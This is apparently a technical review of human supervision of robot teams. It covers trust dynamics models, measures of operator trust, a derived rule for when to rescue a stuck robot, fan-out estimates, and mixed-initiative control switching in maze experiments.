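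One response is to train novices, and another is to fit the robot's autonomy to the person. Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar (2013) took the second approach in *An Adjustable Autonomy Paradigm For Adapting To Expert-Novice Differences*. They worked on teams of robots that lift objects together, a task in which novices and experts differ widely in how well they can drive the robots without dropping anything. Their software modeled the operator's skill and set the robots' level of autonomy to match, so that a weak driver could still be useful to the team.

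Jiang and colleagues similarly propose that exploration robots estimate a person's expertise from their behaviour during the mission. This is likely to be harder than it was for Lewis and colleagues, because a badly chosen waypoint may look harmless until the robot has spent several minutes in the wrong tunnel, whereas a dropped object shows bad driving at once. Timing alone would also be misleading, because a novice who hasn't noticed a problem waits just as long as an expert who has decided to let the robot try.

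## How does trust rise and fall during a mission?

Operators' trust responds to what the robots do after a delay, but estimates of that delay differ widely. One model, based on simulated rescue work with 24 robots, estimates it at between 30 and 90 minutes. Another, based on a simulated search by a formation of robots, implies a few minutes or less. If the longer estimate is right, an operator who starts a mission trusting the robots too much will probably still trust them too much at the end.

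### Operators who lost faith in the planner

The slower model comes from Gao and colleagues. In their experiment, 48 people worked in pairs, watching video from 24 robots that explored a simulated building on their own. Half the pairs shared all the robots, and in the other half each person took 12. The operators marked victims on a map and could take over any robot in their charge. Each pair did three 25-minute trials in the same building, with 34 victims in new places each time. Participants found the fewest victims when they rarely drove the robots, and did no better with a lot of driving than with a moderate amount.

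People spent more time driving in each successive trial (p < 0.001). Many said afterwards that they couldn't trust the planning software because robots kept returning to places they had already searched and left others unexplored. The complaint was plausible because, as Gao, Cummings and Solovey explain in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, the planner allowed a route to double back, although it gave no credit for visiting a place twice.

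Gao and colleagues conclude that people lost trust as they saw more of the planner. The interviews support this, but nobody measured trust during the experiment, and the only questionnaire was the NASA-TLX. People may also have driven more because they were getting better at it, even if their trust in the planner hadn't changed. Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli first reported the experiment in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*. They found that the order of the sessions affected how many victims people found, and they attributed this to learning.

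To build the model, the researchers counted how often each person drove in each trial and used a clustering algorithm to group the 144 results. They set aside seven unusual results, which left groups with low, medium and high driving frequency. People who drove more often felt more time pressure, but their overall workload ratings were no higher.

### Two feedback loops

The model links trust to performance in a loop. The simulated operator judges the planner's capability by comparing the rate at which the team finds victims with the rate the operator expected. If the team finds them at half the expected rate, perceived capability is 50 per cent. Trust moves gradually towards that figure. As trust falls, the operator drives more, so the team finds more victims and perceived capability rises again. This limits how far trust falls.

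Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis that applies a related model to the same data, describes this movement as first-order smoothing. Trust changes at a rate proportional to its distance from perceived capability:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau}.$$

Here $T$ is trust, $C$ is perceived capability and $\tau$ is the time constant, which is how long $T$ takes to close about 63 per cent of its gap with $C$. Someone with a long time constant is slow to change their mind.

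The other loop concerns workload. Gao and colleagues treat the value of the operator's help as

$$H = \frac{n}{n_0}\,g(w),$$

where $n$ is the number of times the operator drives a robot, $n_0$ is a baseline number and $w$ is workload. The factor $g(w)$ barely changes until workload reaches 70 per cent, then drops. Up to that point, more driving finds more victims. Beyond it, each extra takeover adds less, because an overloaded operator helps less effectively. In the model, this is why the people who drove most did no better than the medium group.

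The researchers took the 70 per cent threshold from earlier studies, which measured how much of the time people were busy. But their model measures workload by converting the number of takeovers to a scale from 0 to 100, so the number of takeovers needed to reach the threshold depends on how the scale was set. By the original measure, most operators may already have been overloaded. In each 1,500-second session, they spent an average of 1,167 seconds (78 per cent) driving if they had their own robots and 1,055 seconds (70 per cent) if they shared them. The medium and high groups may have performed equally well for a simpler reason, such as running out of useful places to send robots.

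Because of how perceived capability is defined, the simulated operator also loses trust late in the mission even if the robots search as well as before. Victims become harder to find as fewer remain, but the operator's expectations stay fixed. The definition also counts victims found with the operator's help as evidence of the planner's ability. A real operator who has just driven a robot to a victim by hand would probably not credit the planner.

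Clare's version for simulated drones and a boat replaces the fixed expectations with ones that shift towards what the operator has recently seen. An operator can therefore get used to a poor planner and regain trust in it even if the planner hasn't improved. That may be realistic, but it would make rising trust an unreliable sign that calibration is improving.

### How long would a wrong starting level last?

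The researchers matched the model to the three groups by changing only two numbers, the starting level of trust and the time constant. These numbers give a rough idea of how quickly a mission could correct someone's trust. Suppose that perceived capability stays at 50 per cent throughout. This is a first-order reading of the model, because in the full version capability changes with the search. Trust after $t$ seconds is then

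$$T(t) = 50 + (T_0 - 50)\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $T_0$ is the starting level. For the group that drove least, trust after a 1,500-second trial is $50 + 45e^{-1500/5400}$, or about 84 per cent.

| Group | Starting trust | Time constant | Trust after 25 minutes | Trust after an hour | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove least | 95% | 5,400 s | 84% | 73% | 62 minutes |
| Medium | 60% | 3,600 s | 57% | 54% | 42 minutes |
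| Drove most | 15% | 1,800 s | 35% | 45% | 21 minutes |

On these figures, one 25-minute mission is too short to correct a badly wrong starting level of trust. An hour, the length of the Subterranean Challenge final, would be nearly enough for people who began with too little trust, but the trust of those who began with too much would still be far above 50 per cent. The people who most need correcting also change most slowly, so what an operator believes before launch could matter more than anything the robots do during the mission. CSIRO's operators revised their opinions, but they had watched several complete missions without intervening.

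Clare tested whether initial trust matters by briefing people differently before they supervised simulated vehicles. Among frequent video-game players, who tended to trust the software too much, those briefed to trust it less performed 10 per cent better than those briefed to trust it more. This evidence is stronger than that from the 24-robot groups because the researchers controlled the briefings. But the benefit appeared in one subgroup, and the vehicles were not ground robots.

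### Why the good fit proves little

The three groups were self-selected, so the low group may have been less attentive rather than more trusting. Finding more victims may also have been partly a cause of more driving, not just a result of it. *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* reports that an operator who noticed a victim would typically take over the robot to bring the victim back into view before marking it. Each pair's total driving time did not correlate with the number of victims the pair found, although pairs that drove more explored more of the building.

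The experiment also tested alerts after people had spent 30 seconds on one robot. When the software then switched them to another robot automatically, they drove an average of 50 times per session, for about 22 seconds at a time. When it only suggested a switch, they drove an average of 42 times, for about 29 seconds at a time. The clustering used how often people drove, so some results may have landed in a higher group because of the alerts. Each person also contributed three results, one with each kind of alert, so the same person could belong to different groups. For both reasons, the groups are hard to read as fixed types of people with high or low trust.

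With those groups, the model reproduced the final number of victims found to within 2.3 per cent. The close match is less impressive because the researchers chose the starting levels and time constants to fit the data. They had also assumed that people who drove least started with the most trust and changed it most slowly, so a good fit can't confirm this. In every group, the number of victims found rises and then levels off, and many models would produce such a curve.

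How often people drove is a harder test of the model, because changes in trust should affect driving. The model explained 81 per cent of the variation over time in the medium group, 41 per cent in the high group and 20 per cent in the low group. Gao and colleagues point out that the low group's driving hardly varied, which left little to explain. But this also makes it poor evidence for a time constant of 5,400 seconds, since trust may have changed slowly or these people may have driven equally rarely however much they trusted the planner.

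The researchers acknowledge that other variables might also separate the groups, and that fitting one data set doesn't validate a model. The model's general claim, that people judge the robots against what they expected and change their minds slowly, is still believable, but its time constants are much less certain.

### Trust that falls and rises at different speeds

In the 24-robot model, a person's trust rises and falls at the same speed. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) let the two speeds differ in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. They also asked people about their trust during the task instead of inferring it from their driving.

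Fifty-one people supervised a ring of simulated robots searching a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. They could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, but they couldn't drive a robot. They also solved subtraction problems for extra points. Before each session, a 14-item questionnaire measured their starting level of trust. During the session, they reported whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and each rise or fall moved the recorded level by 5 percentage points. If someone made no report for 45 seconds, the simulation paused. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second.

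The model is a switched linear system, meaning that it uses one simple equation while the robots are doing well and another while they are doing badly. Both have the form

$$T_{k+1} = A\,T_k + B\,P_k + G,$$

where $T_k$ is trust at step $k$ and $P_k$ is the robots' recent performance. $A$ sets how much of the present level carries over, $B$ sets the effect of performance, and $G$ is a constant push. Four further versions of the equation apply only when trust is almost at 0 or 100 per cent, and keep it within those limits.

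Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate since the start. The robots therefore count as doing badly only when they find survivors at less than half their average rate. The researchers chose the time window for the recent rate by testing lengths from 5 seconds to 2 minutes.

They then grouped people by their values of $A$ in good and bad spells. A value closer to 1 means trust changes more slowly. If each step lasts one second, as the windows suggest, the time constant is about $1/(1-A)$ seconds.

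| Type | Share | Number of people the share matches | Time constant when robots do badly | Time constant when robots do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 29 | about 500 s | about 330 s |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 16 | about 80 s | about 330 s |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 4 | about 250 s | about 35 s |

The shares match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, not 51. Williams and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other two. Their absence hardly affects the largest type, but one or two more people could considerably change the optimistic type, which has only four.

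Williams and colleagues describe the pessimists as quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and the optimists as the reverse. The labels fit the speeds in the table, but $A$ controls only how fast trust moves, while $B$ and $G$ help determine its direction. For the pessimists, the results are strange. Their average $B$ is negative in both good and bad spells, so finding survivors faster lowers their trust. In a bad spell, the printed values also move trust towards about 78 per cent or higher, so a pessimist at 60 per cent would gain trust while the robots did badly. Averaging the members' values may have produced an equation that describes none of them. Whatever the cause, it would be risky to use the printed values to predict a real operator's trust.

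The accuracy tests are also less favourable to the group models than they look. Williams and colleagues compared the models by their worst error for any one participant. The pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller worst errors than models fitted to each individual, which the researchers attribute to the individual models fitting the first session too closely. They may be right, but if each group's figure covers only its own members, the worst error among 4 or 16 people will tend to be smaller than the worst among everyone. A fair test would compare both types of model on the same people.

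### Minutes or hours?

The time constants in this experiment range from about half a minute to eight minutes, while those for the 24 robots range from 30 to 90 minutes. If the shorter ones are right, the effect of a wrong starting level of trust would mostly disappear early in the mission.

The results probably differ in part because the researchers recorded different things. Williams and colleagues asked people how they felt, while Gao and colleagues looked at how often people drove. An operator may lose trust within a minute of seeing a robot get stuck, yet keep the same habits for the rest of the mission. Frequent reporting may also have made trust look more changeable, since people who must answer at least every 45 seconds may feel that something ought to have changed. The Williams experiment is better evidence of how fast attitudes change because it measured them. The Gao experiment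 is closer to what matters in the field, which is whether people step in. Neither used a real robot, and explaining the difference would require both kinds of record from the same operators.

### Asking people or watching what they do

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire after the run. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, point out that this hides changes during the run and gives too much weight to the run's beginning and end. Asking more often helps in a laboratory, but Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that pop-up surveys would be unwelcome in a dangerous mission and note that people interpret the questions differently.

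The alternative is to infer trust from behaviour. A robot's software can count takeovers without interrupting the operator, and operators who trust a robot should take over less. However, a takeover is an imperfect sign of low trust, because operators also take over for other reasons, such as to turn a camera towards a victim, as in the 24-robot experiment.

Counting how often people switch modes can be a misleading way to measure their trust in a robot. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues analysed data from people who took a real ground robot through a slalom course, switching between an autonomous mode and one in which they shared control. The researchers made the autonomous mode unreliable for part of each run, and a recorded message warned people after every wrong turn. Only 39 of the 400 mode switches followed a warning, so about nine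 in ten had some other trigger.

Among people who did switch after a warning, those who let more warnings build up first trusted the robot less (correlation −0.40) but spent more of the run in autonomous mode (0.42). Judging their trust by how much they used the autonomy would therefore have given the wrong answer. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people couldn't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way of controlling it. The course was also deliberately demanding and included a second task, so that people would need the autonomy to finish in time. They may have kept using a robot they distrusted because they had no practical alternative. The researchers propose the number of warnings before a switch and the delay between the last warning and the switch as better signs of falling trust.

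*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), an earlier analysis from the same project, found that drops in reliability affected people's trust, but that trust depended more strongly on their own actions than on the robot's performance. This is a problem for both models, because a model that takes only the robots' results as input leaves out the effect of the operator's actions. An operator who drives badly could lose trust in a robot that worked correctly.

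### Recent work with ground robots

People can also lose trust in robots that stop responding. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which one person worked with two robots that stopped responding partway through. Webb and Hunt discuss what appears to be the same experiment, with 22 participants and two rovers in a test area of about 200 square metres. One participant said that in a real gas leak they would have died waiting, and added, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Robots often lose radio contact underground, so their operators could lose trust in them for reasons unrelated to how well they search.

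The researchers tracked everyone's movements and surveyed their trust before and after the mission. Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the rover they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that software could use this measure as an early warning of falling trust. The method might suit a firefighter walking beside a robot, but it would not help a supervisor at a base station. Eye tracking or heart-rate sensors would work better there, though stress from the mission could easily look like distrust.

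Webb and Hunt propose combining several such signs in a Bayesian network, which updates the probability of a hidden state as evidence comes in. The evidence could include takeovers, close monitoring, frustrated remarks and which tasks a person hands over. *Tele-Traversability* similarly recommends treating trust as a hidden state that changes over time, instead of a single survey score. This is a sensible way to handle takeovers, because software could give less weight to a takeover that happened when time was short or the operator was marking a victim. The approach is still a proposal, and researchers would need to show that its estimates match what operators report.

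In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), Dallas, Getachew and colleagues compared trust in real and simulated ground robots. Twenty-eight people guarded computer servers in two buildings with the help of wheeled patrol robots. Half the participants worked on a real campus and half in a virtual copy of it. They completed a trust questionnaire before the first of three 15-minute trials and after each trial. Their scores did not change significantly over time (p = 0.13) or differ significantly between the two settings.

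Participants' behaviour and remarks differed more between the two settings than their scores did. In the real buildings, people mostly stayed in the monitoring room and liked to check the robots' alerts themselves. In the virtual ones, they patrolled more often and spoke of the robots as assistants. One participant in the real buildings said, "I think in the beginning, I was relying on them too much", and described making more independent decisions later. With 14 people in each setting, the questionnaire could have missed a modest change in trust. Trust may also have stayed the same while people learned when to rely on the robots. Either way, similar trust scores in a simulator and in the field don't guarantee that operators will treat the robots the same way.

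## How long should an operator wait before stepping in?

An operator watching a stuck robot should keep waiting as long as its chance of freeing itself is worth more than the work it loses in the meantime. That chance usually falls the longer the robot has been stuck, so there is a best moment to stop waiting. People already use rough versions of this rule. In Jiang and colleagues' study in the tunnel simulator, one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because "it sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time". For their later study of alerts, Jiang and colleagues used simulated runs to tune a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. An operator can't tell from either rule when a longer or shorter wait would be better.

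We derived the waiting rule ourselves, and its example uses assumed numbers. The measures of how long an operator can neglect a robot and how many robots one person can manage come from published research.

### Deriving the rule

The calculation needs three quantities:

- $v$ is the output that a working robot produces per second, such as square metres explored.
- $C$ is the full cost of intervening, in the same units. It includes the robot's time, attention taken from other robots, the risk of damage and the chance that the attempt fails.
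- $h(t)$ is the chance per second that the robot frees itself, given that it has already been stuck for $t$ seconds.

Suppose the operator compares intervening now with waiting for one more short moment, $dt$. Waiting loses $v\,dt$ of output, because a stuck robot produces nothing. But there is a probability $h(t)\,dt$ that the robot frees itself in that moment, which saves the operator the whole cost $C$. Waiting therefore pays while $h(t)\,C > v$, or

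$$h(t) > \frac{v}{C}.$$

To see why this gives a single best waiting time, consider a plan to wait $T$ seconds and then step in if the robot is still stuck. If $S(t)$ is the probability that it is still stuck after $t$ seconds, the expected cost of the plan is

$$J(T) = v\int_0^T S(t)\,dt + C\,S(T).$$

The first term is the output lost while waiting, and the second is the cost of a rescue multiplied by the chance of needing one. Since $S$ shrinks at the rate $h(t)S(t)$, differentiating gives

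$$J'(T) = S(T)\,\bigl[v - h(T)\,C\bigr].$$

Waiting longer lowers the cost while $h(T)$ is above $v/C$ and raises it once $h(T)$ is below. If $h$ only decreases, it crosses $v/C$ at most once, so the operator never has a reason to resume waiting.

$h(t)$ is likely to fall over time for two reasons. Robots often try their easiest escapes first. The easy cases also clear up early, so the robots still stuck after half a minute are mostly the hard ones. This second effect makes $h(t)$ fall even if no individual robot's chance of escaping changes.

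The rule can mislead if $h$ rises later. Suppose the software starts a recovery routine after 30 seconds that works 60 per cent of the time. An operator who looks only one second ahead might step in at 22 seconds, although waiting about eight seconds longer could avoid most rescues. A designer who knows about the routine should compare $J(T)$ for waits that end before the routine and waits that end after it.

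Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, published the closest derivation, but in their case software waits for a person. Their software assistants passed decisions to users, such as whether to attend a meeting, while colleagues might already be waiting in the room. They too find the best time to take a decision back by differentiating an expected value. They show that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from delay doesn't grow at an increasing rate, an assistant that has handed over a decision should leave it with the user. Similarly, for a stuck robot with constant $h$, waiting is either worthwhile for as long as the robot is stuck or never worthwhile.

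An early version of the assistants used a fixed five-minute limit, and when time ran out, one assistant wrongly cancelled the research group's weekly meeting. A fixed limit for stuck robots has the same weakness, because the downsides of acting vary by case.

### A worked example

Suppose that a working robot explores $v = 0.5$ square metres per second and that intervening reduces the area explored by $C = 30$ square metres on average. That loss could consist of 10 square metres from 20 seconds of the robot's lost work, 10 from work lost by the rest of the team, 6 from a 1 per cent chance of wrecking a robot that could still explore 600 square metres, and 4 from a 13 per cent chance of having to repeat the attempt.

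The threshold $v/C$ is then $1/60$ per second. In other words, a rescue costs as much as 60 seconds of a robot's work. Suppose also that

$$h(t) = 0.05\,e^{-t/20},$$

so the robot starts with a 5 per cent chance per second of freeing itself, and this chance halves about every 14 seconds. Setting $h(t)$ equal to $1/60$ gives

$$t = 20\ln 3 \approx 22 \text{ seconds}.$$

| Longest wait | Chance the robot has freed itself by then | Expected cost, in square metres |
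|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30.0 |
| 10 s | 33% | 24.3 |
| 22 s | 49% | 23.0 |
| 40 s | 58% | 24.3 |
| 60 s | 61% | 27.3 |
| 120 s | 63% | 38.0 |

The operator doesn't need to time the wait precisely, because the loss from waiting anywhere from 10 to 40 seconds is at most about 6 per cent greater than with the best wait. But waiting two minutes is worse than stepping in at once. A robot still stuck at 22 seconds has a 28 per cent chance of eventually freeing itself, but too much of that chance comes too late to justify the work lost by waiting.

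Changing $C$ also has a fairly small effect on the best wait. Doubling $C$ to 60 square metres adds only 14 seconds, although if $C$ is below 10 square metres, the operator shouldn't wait at all. The shape of $h(t)$ also affects the best wait. If half of all stuck robots had a steady 10 per cent chance per second of getting free and the other half had none, $h(t)$ would still start at 5 per cent, but the best wait would be 16 seconds.

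### When the answer changes

If a second robot is stuck, the operator has to choose which robot to help and when. Suppose that each rescue takes 20 seconds, robot A has just got stuck and robot B has been stuck for a minute. Over the next 20 seconds, A has a 47 per cent chance of freeing itself and B only 3 per cent, so the operator should help B immediately. By the time B is moving, A has either freed itself or nearly reached the end of its 22-second wait. If both got stuck at the same moment, the operator should start helping one after about 17 seconds, because the other can still free itself while the operator is busy.

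The best wait can be longer if the robots that are still working are likely to need orders soon. If a rescue would make the rest of the team lose 20 square metres instead of 10, $C$ rises to about 41 and the best wait rises to 28 seconds.

Near the end of a mission, $C$ shrinks because damage and lost attention both reduce the explored area by less. With two minutes left, if a wrecked robot loses at most 60 square metres instead of 600 and attention is worth a quarter as much as before, $C$ falls to about 15 and the wait to about eight seconds. But in roughly the last half-minute, a rescue would lose more area than the robot could still explore, so the operator should not attempt one.

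Waiting is wrong when a robot is about to fall. Let $g$ be the chance per second of a fall and $D$ the amount by which a fall is worse than a rescue. Each second of waiting now costs $v + gD$, so it pays only if

$$h(t) > \frac{v + gD}{C}.$$

With 20 minutes left, $D$ is about 600 square metres. Even a 1 in 600 chance of falling each second is then enough to make stepping in immediately better than waiting. This assumes that the intervention makes a fall less likely. A hurried takeover by joystick could tip the robot over, so a stop command may be the best intervention.

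A rescue can also become harder while the operator waits, for example if a tracked robot digs itself into mud. In that case, the increase in $C$ per second replaces $gD$ in the formula.

### How many robots can one person manage?

How much performance suffers when an operator attends to one robot depends on how often the others need attention. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes this need with two measures. Neglect time is how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator can expect to spend bringing it back to peak performance. Together, they describe a robot's neglect tolerance.

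Neglect time differs from the wait in the rule above, because it is how long the operator can look away from a robot that starts out working well. Dividing it by interaction time gives the number of other robots the operator can serve before the first needs attention again. Adding that first robot gives the fan-out, an upper limit on how many identical robots one person can manage:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

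If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, the fan-out is four. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* used a related equation based on activity time, which is how long a robot stays active after an instruction.

To measure neglect tolerance, Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. They made the students neglect each robot for set periods by giving them arithmetic problems or a second robot to guide. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a series of waypoints performed at about 40 per cent of its capacity, while robots under joystick control, or told only what to do at the next junction, were at or near zero. Crandall and Goodrich, who appear to report the same experiment in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, also found that performance fell as the mazes gained more branches and clutter. How long an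 operator can neglect a robot therefore depends on its surroundings as well as on the robot.

Fan-out assumes that robots work independently. Crandall and colleagues tested predictions based on this assumption with 24 people, who each guided three robots towards goals that any of them could collect. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but underestimated performance in complex ones when most of the robots needed an instruction at each junction. People had spread the robots out and ignored any with no goal nearby. Search robots also depend on each other, because one can cover ground that another has missed.

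The formula also assumes that the operator attends to a robot as soon as it needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) corrects this by adding waiting time to interaction time. In the 60-second example, an average wait of 10 seconds cuts the fan-out from four to three. Cummings and Mitchell measured waits while 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue behind another aircraft and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Including waits cut the estimated number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. Each version of the software had only three users, so the percentages are rough.

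The unnoticed problems also affect the waiting rule, because $t$ is measured from when the robot gets stuck, not from when the operator notices. In the worked example, an operator who finds a robot that has been stuck for a minute should step in at once.

The simple formula can overestimate fan-out, as Team MARBLE's interventions in the 2021 final show. The five interventions averaged 217 seconds. If all four robots ran for the full hour, they worked for about 2,660 seconds of robot time per intervention, which gives a fan-out of 13. But the supervisor also had to check detections, and one robot took ten minutes to get through the fog. Fan-out is useful for comparing designs and ruling out teams too large for one operator, but an operator can't use it to decide when to help a particular robot.

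### Estimating the numbers from logs

A team can estimate $h(t)$ by recording how long each robot was stuck and whether it freed itself. The estimate for any interval is the number of robots that freed themselves during it divided by the total time robots spent stuck in it. If four robots freed themselves between 20 and 30 seconds after getting stuck, and robots spent a total of 400 seconds stuck in that interval, then $h$ is about 0.01 per second there, which is below the threshold in the example. Software engineers face a similar problem when deciding how long to let a task run before restarting it. Okamura and Dohi (2016) developed an algorithm that estimates the best restart policy from recorded processing times.

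The log should include rescued robots up to the moment of rescue. Leaving them out would make self-recovery look too common, while counting them as permanently stuck would make it look too rare. Even then, the estimate is biased if operators quickly rescue the hopeless cases, because the remaining robots are the ones most likely to free themselves. Missions in which the operator may only watch, like half of those in Brisbane, avoid this problem. In training runs, a team could also delay rescues by random amounts, as long as the robot is in no danger.

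The robot's own lost time is the easiest part of $C$ to measure. In the outdoor trial by Jiang and colleagues, the Spot took an average of 14 seconds to resume useful exploration after an alert from the fixed rule. It explored about 0.95 square metres per second in the sessions without alerts, so in 14 seconds it could have explored about 13 square metres, or somewhat more because the 0.95 figure includes time spent stuck.

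To estimate the loss when an operator attends to one robot, a team could compare what the other robots achieve during rescues with what they achieve at similar moments when no rescue is under way. The team also needs to count damage and failed attempts. If half of all attempts fail and the operator has to start again each time, the expected loss per rescue doubles.

Replayed simulations can fill some of the gaps. Jiang and colleagues published only the average gain across their 40 replayed moments. Sorting such replays by how long the robot had been stuck would show how its chance of recovering alone changes with time. But the simulated operators in Jiang's study had no other robots to neglect, so the replays leave out much of $C$.

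*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used far more replays, though with simulated robot arms. The researchers saved each run at regular intervals and restarted it many times from each saved point, either letting the arm carry on or first making it perform a fixed recovery movement. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 had a point from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. With the recovery movement as an option, 34 did. The cost of stepping in, $C$, therefore depends on the kind of help available, and a ground team should estimate it separately for waypoints and teleoperation.

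The results of these replays also depend on how much randomness the researchers add. In the 61 failed runs that they could replay exactly, carrying on without added randomness never succeeded. They therefore added small random errors to the arm's movements, but didn't match the size of these errors to real robots. An estimate of $h(t)$ from a ground-robot simulator would have the same weakness.

### Using the rule somewhere new

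A robot that usually frees itself from loose gravel may never escape from a collapsed doorway, so an $h(t)$ estimated from old logs can be wrong at a new site or after a software update. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned one failure detector to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs, but on unfamiliar tasks it did so in 26.5 per cent. When Crandall and colleagues took their robots from the simulator into a condemned building, the real robot's position estimate was imprecise, so it sometimes misplaced the operator's waypoints. An intervention that takes little effort in simulation may therefore need several attempts in the field.

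Moderate errors in $h(t)$ reduce performance only slightly. If robots at a new site free themselves half as often as in the worked example, the best wait falls to about eight seconds. An operator who still waits 22 seconds loses about 1.5 square metres more per incident than one who waits eight. If the robots never free themselves, the 22-second wait wastes 11 square metres.

An operator who knows nothing about $h(t)$ can still limit the loss by waiting until the lost output equals the loss from a rescue, $C$. This is the solution to the ski-rental problem in computer science, in which someone must decide when to stop renting skis and buy them. In the example, the operator would wait $C/v = 60$ seconds. If the robot frees itself before then, the operator has lost less than a rescue would have lost. If it doesn't, the total loss is twice that of stepping in at once, which is the worst case.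 This bound holds only if the operator has a reasonable estimate of $C$ and the robot is in no danger while it waits.

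## Should the robot be able to ask for help or change who is in control?

A waiting rule helps only if the operator notices that a robot is stuck, and operators with several robots often don't. Software on the robot can watch for trouble constantly, then either ask the operator for help or change the mode of control itself. The evidence for asking is stronger. People supervising a real robot covered more ground, with less workload, when a trained program chose the moments to ask for help. Software that takes or hands over control did well in simulation, but on a physical robot it did no better than letting the operator decide when to switch, and some people ended up competing with it for control.

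### Switching against a fixed mode

The maze experiment with the laser noise and the shape-matching cards is the main evidence that switching helps at all. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) first reported it in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*. Switching saved only 16 seconds over the joystick, but the difference in safety was bigger. People hit something 2.43 times per run with the joystick, 0.61 times with waypoints and 0.57 times when they could switch.

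Recordings of the joystick runs showed that most collisions happened while people were trying to drive and answer the cards at once. The researchers had told them to put the cards first and drive only if they could manage both. With a switch, they could hand over the driving instead of leaving the robot parked or driving it carelessly.

Average workload on the NASA-TLX was 48 with the joystick, 35 with waypoints and 41 when participants switched between the two. They found switching "more stressful and demanding" than waypoints but also "more fun", and many preferred it. Deciding when to switch seems to take effort, which is one reason to let software decide.

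The experiment's design favoured switching, because a robot limited to one mode had to cross a stretch that the researchers had made hard for that mode. Participants also had a complete map and had passed a training course in every mode. Trained people can evidently switch modes well when each mode has an obvious weakness, but they would gain less from switching if the robot's navigation seldom failed.

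### How the switcher decides

Chiou and colleagues then built the Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher, or EMICS, which can change the mode as well as the operator. The "expert" is a second path planner that runs alongside the robot's own. It works from a clean map, without unexpected obstacles or sensor noise, so its speed is roughly the best the robot could manage. The program works as follows:

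1. The operator sets a destination, and the expert planner calculates the speed $s_E$ at which the robot should be moving towards it.
2. The program subtracts the robot's actual speed $s_R$ to get the error, $e_t = s_E - s_R$.
3. It smooths the error so that a brief slowdown counts for little: $E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$.
4. If the smoothed error is large and the robot isn't reversing, the program changes the mode, from joystick to autonomous navigation or the other way. It leaves a reversing robot alone because whoever is driving is probably backing out of trouble.
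5. An alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen announce the change. The operator can undo it with a button on the joypad.

The researchers set the threshold for a large error using the early version of the program, which they had tuned to match people's switches in the maze. According to the journal version by Chiou and colleagues, the tuning penalised any proposed switch that fell more than five seconds from a real one. The best threshold was 0.07 metres per second.

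Because that version switched too often, the researchers replaced its threshold with fuzzy logic, which lets an error be partly "medium" and partly "large". The change is fairly small, since on the published curves "large" outweighs "medium" from about 0.074 metres per second, almost the old threshold. Not intervening when a robot is reversing may have done more to reduce the switching.

It still acts quickly. The robot's acceleration limits cap the error at 0.1 metres per second, and a robot standing still short of its goal has that maximum error. Starting from zero, the smoothed error then passes 0.074 after 22 updates, which is a little over two seconds if the program updates ten times a second. The error is the same whether the driver has turned away to do something else or stopped to look at an object.

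The method also needs a map and a known destination. A robot exploring an unmapped cave often has neither, so its designers would need another measure of progress, such as new ground covered per minute.

### Faster in the maze, but not in a real building

Sixteen of the original participants returned to the simulated maze seven months later. Each did one run in which only the software could change the mode and one in which either the software or the participant could. The researchers compared these runs with the same people's earlier runs under human-initiative control.

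| Average per run | Only the operator switches | Only the software switches | Either may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time for one set of cards | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Changes of mode | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed-initiative control was 44 seconds faster than human-initiative control, but the software is unlikely to account for all of that difference. It made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four people. To save 44 seconds, each of its switches would have had to save about 34 seconds, nearly as long as a whole set of cards took. That could happen if the operator had left the robot standing while working through the cards. Practice probably explains much of the gain, because everyone had already been through this maze in all three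 original conditions.

The software may also have helped even when it didn't switch control, by letting people concentrate on the cards. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "do something meaningful".

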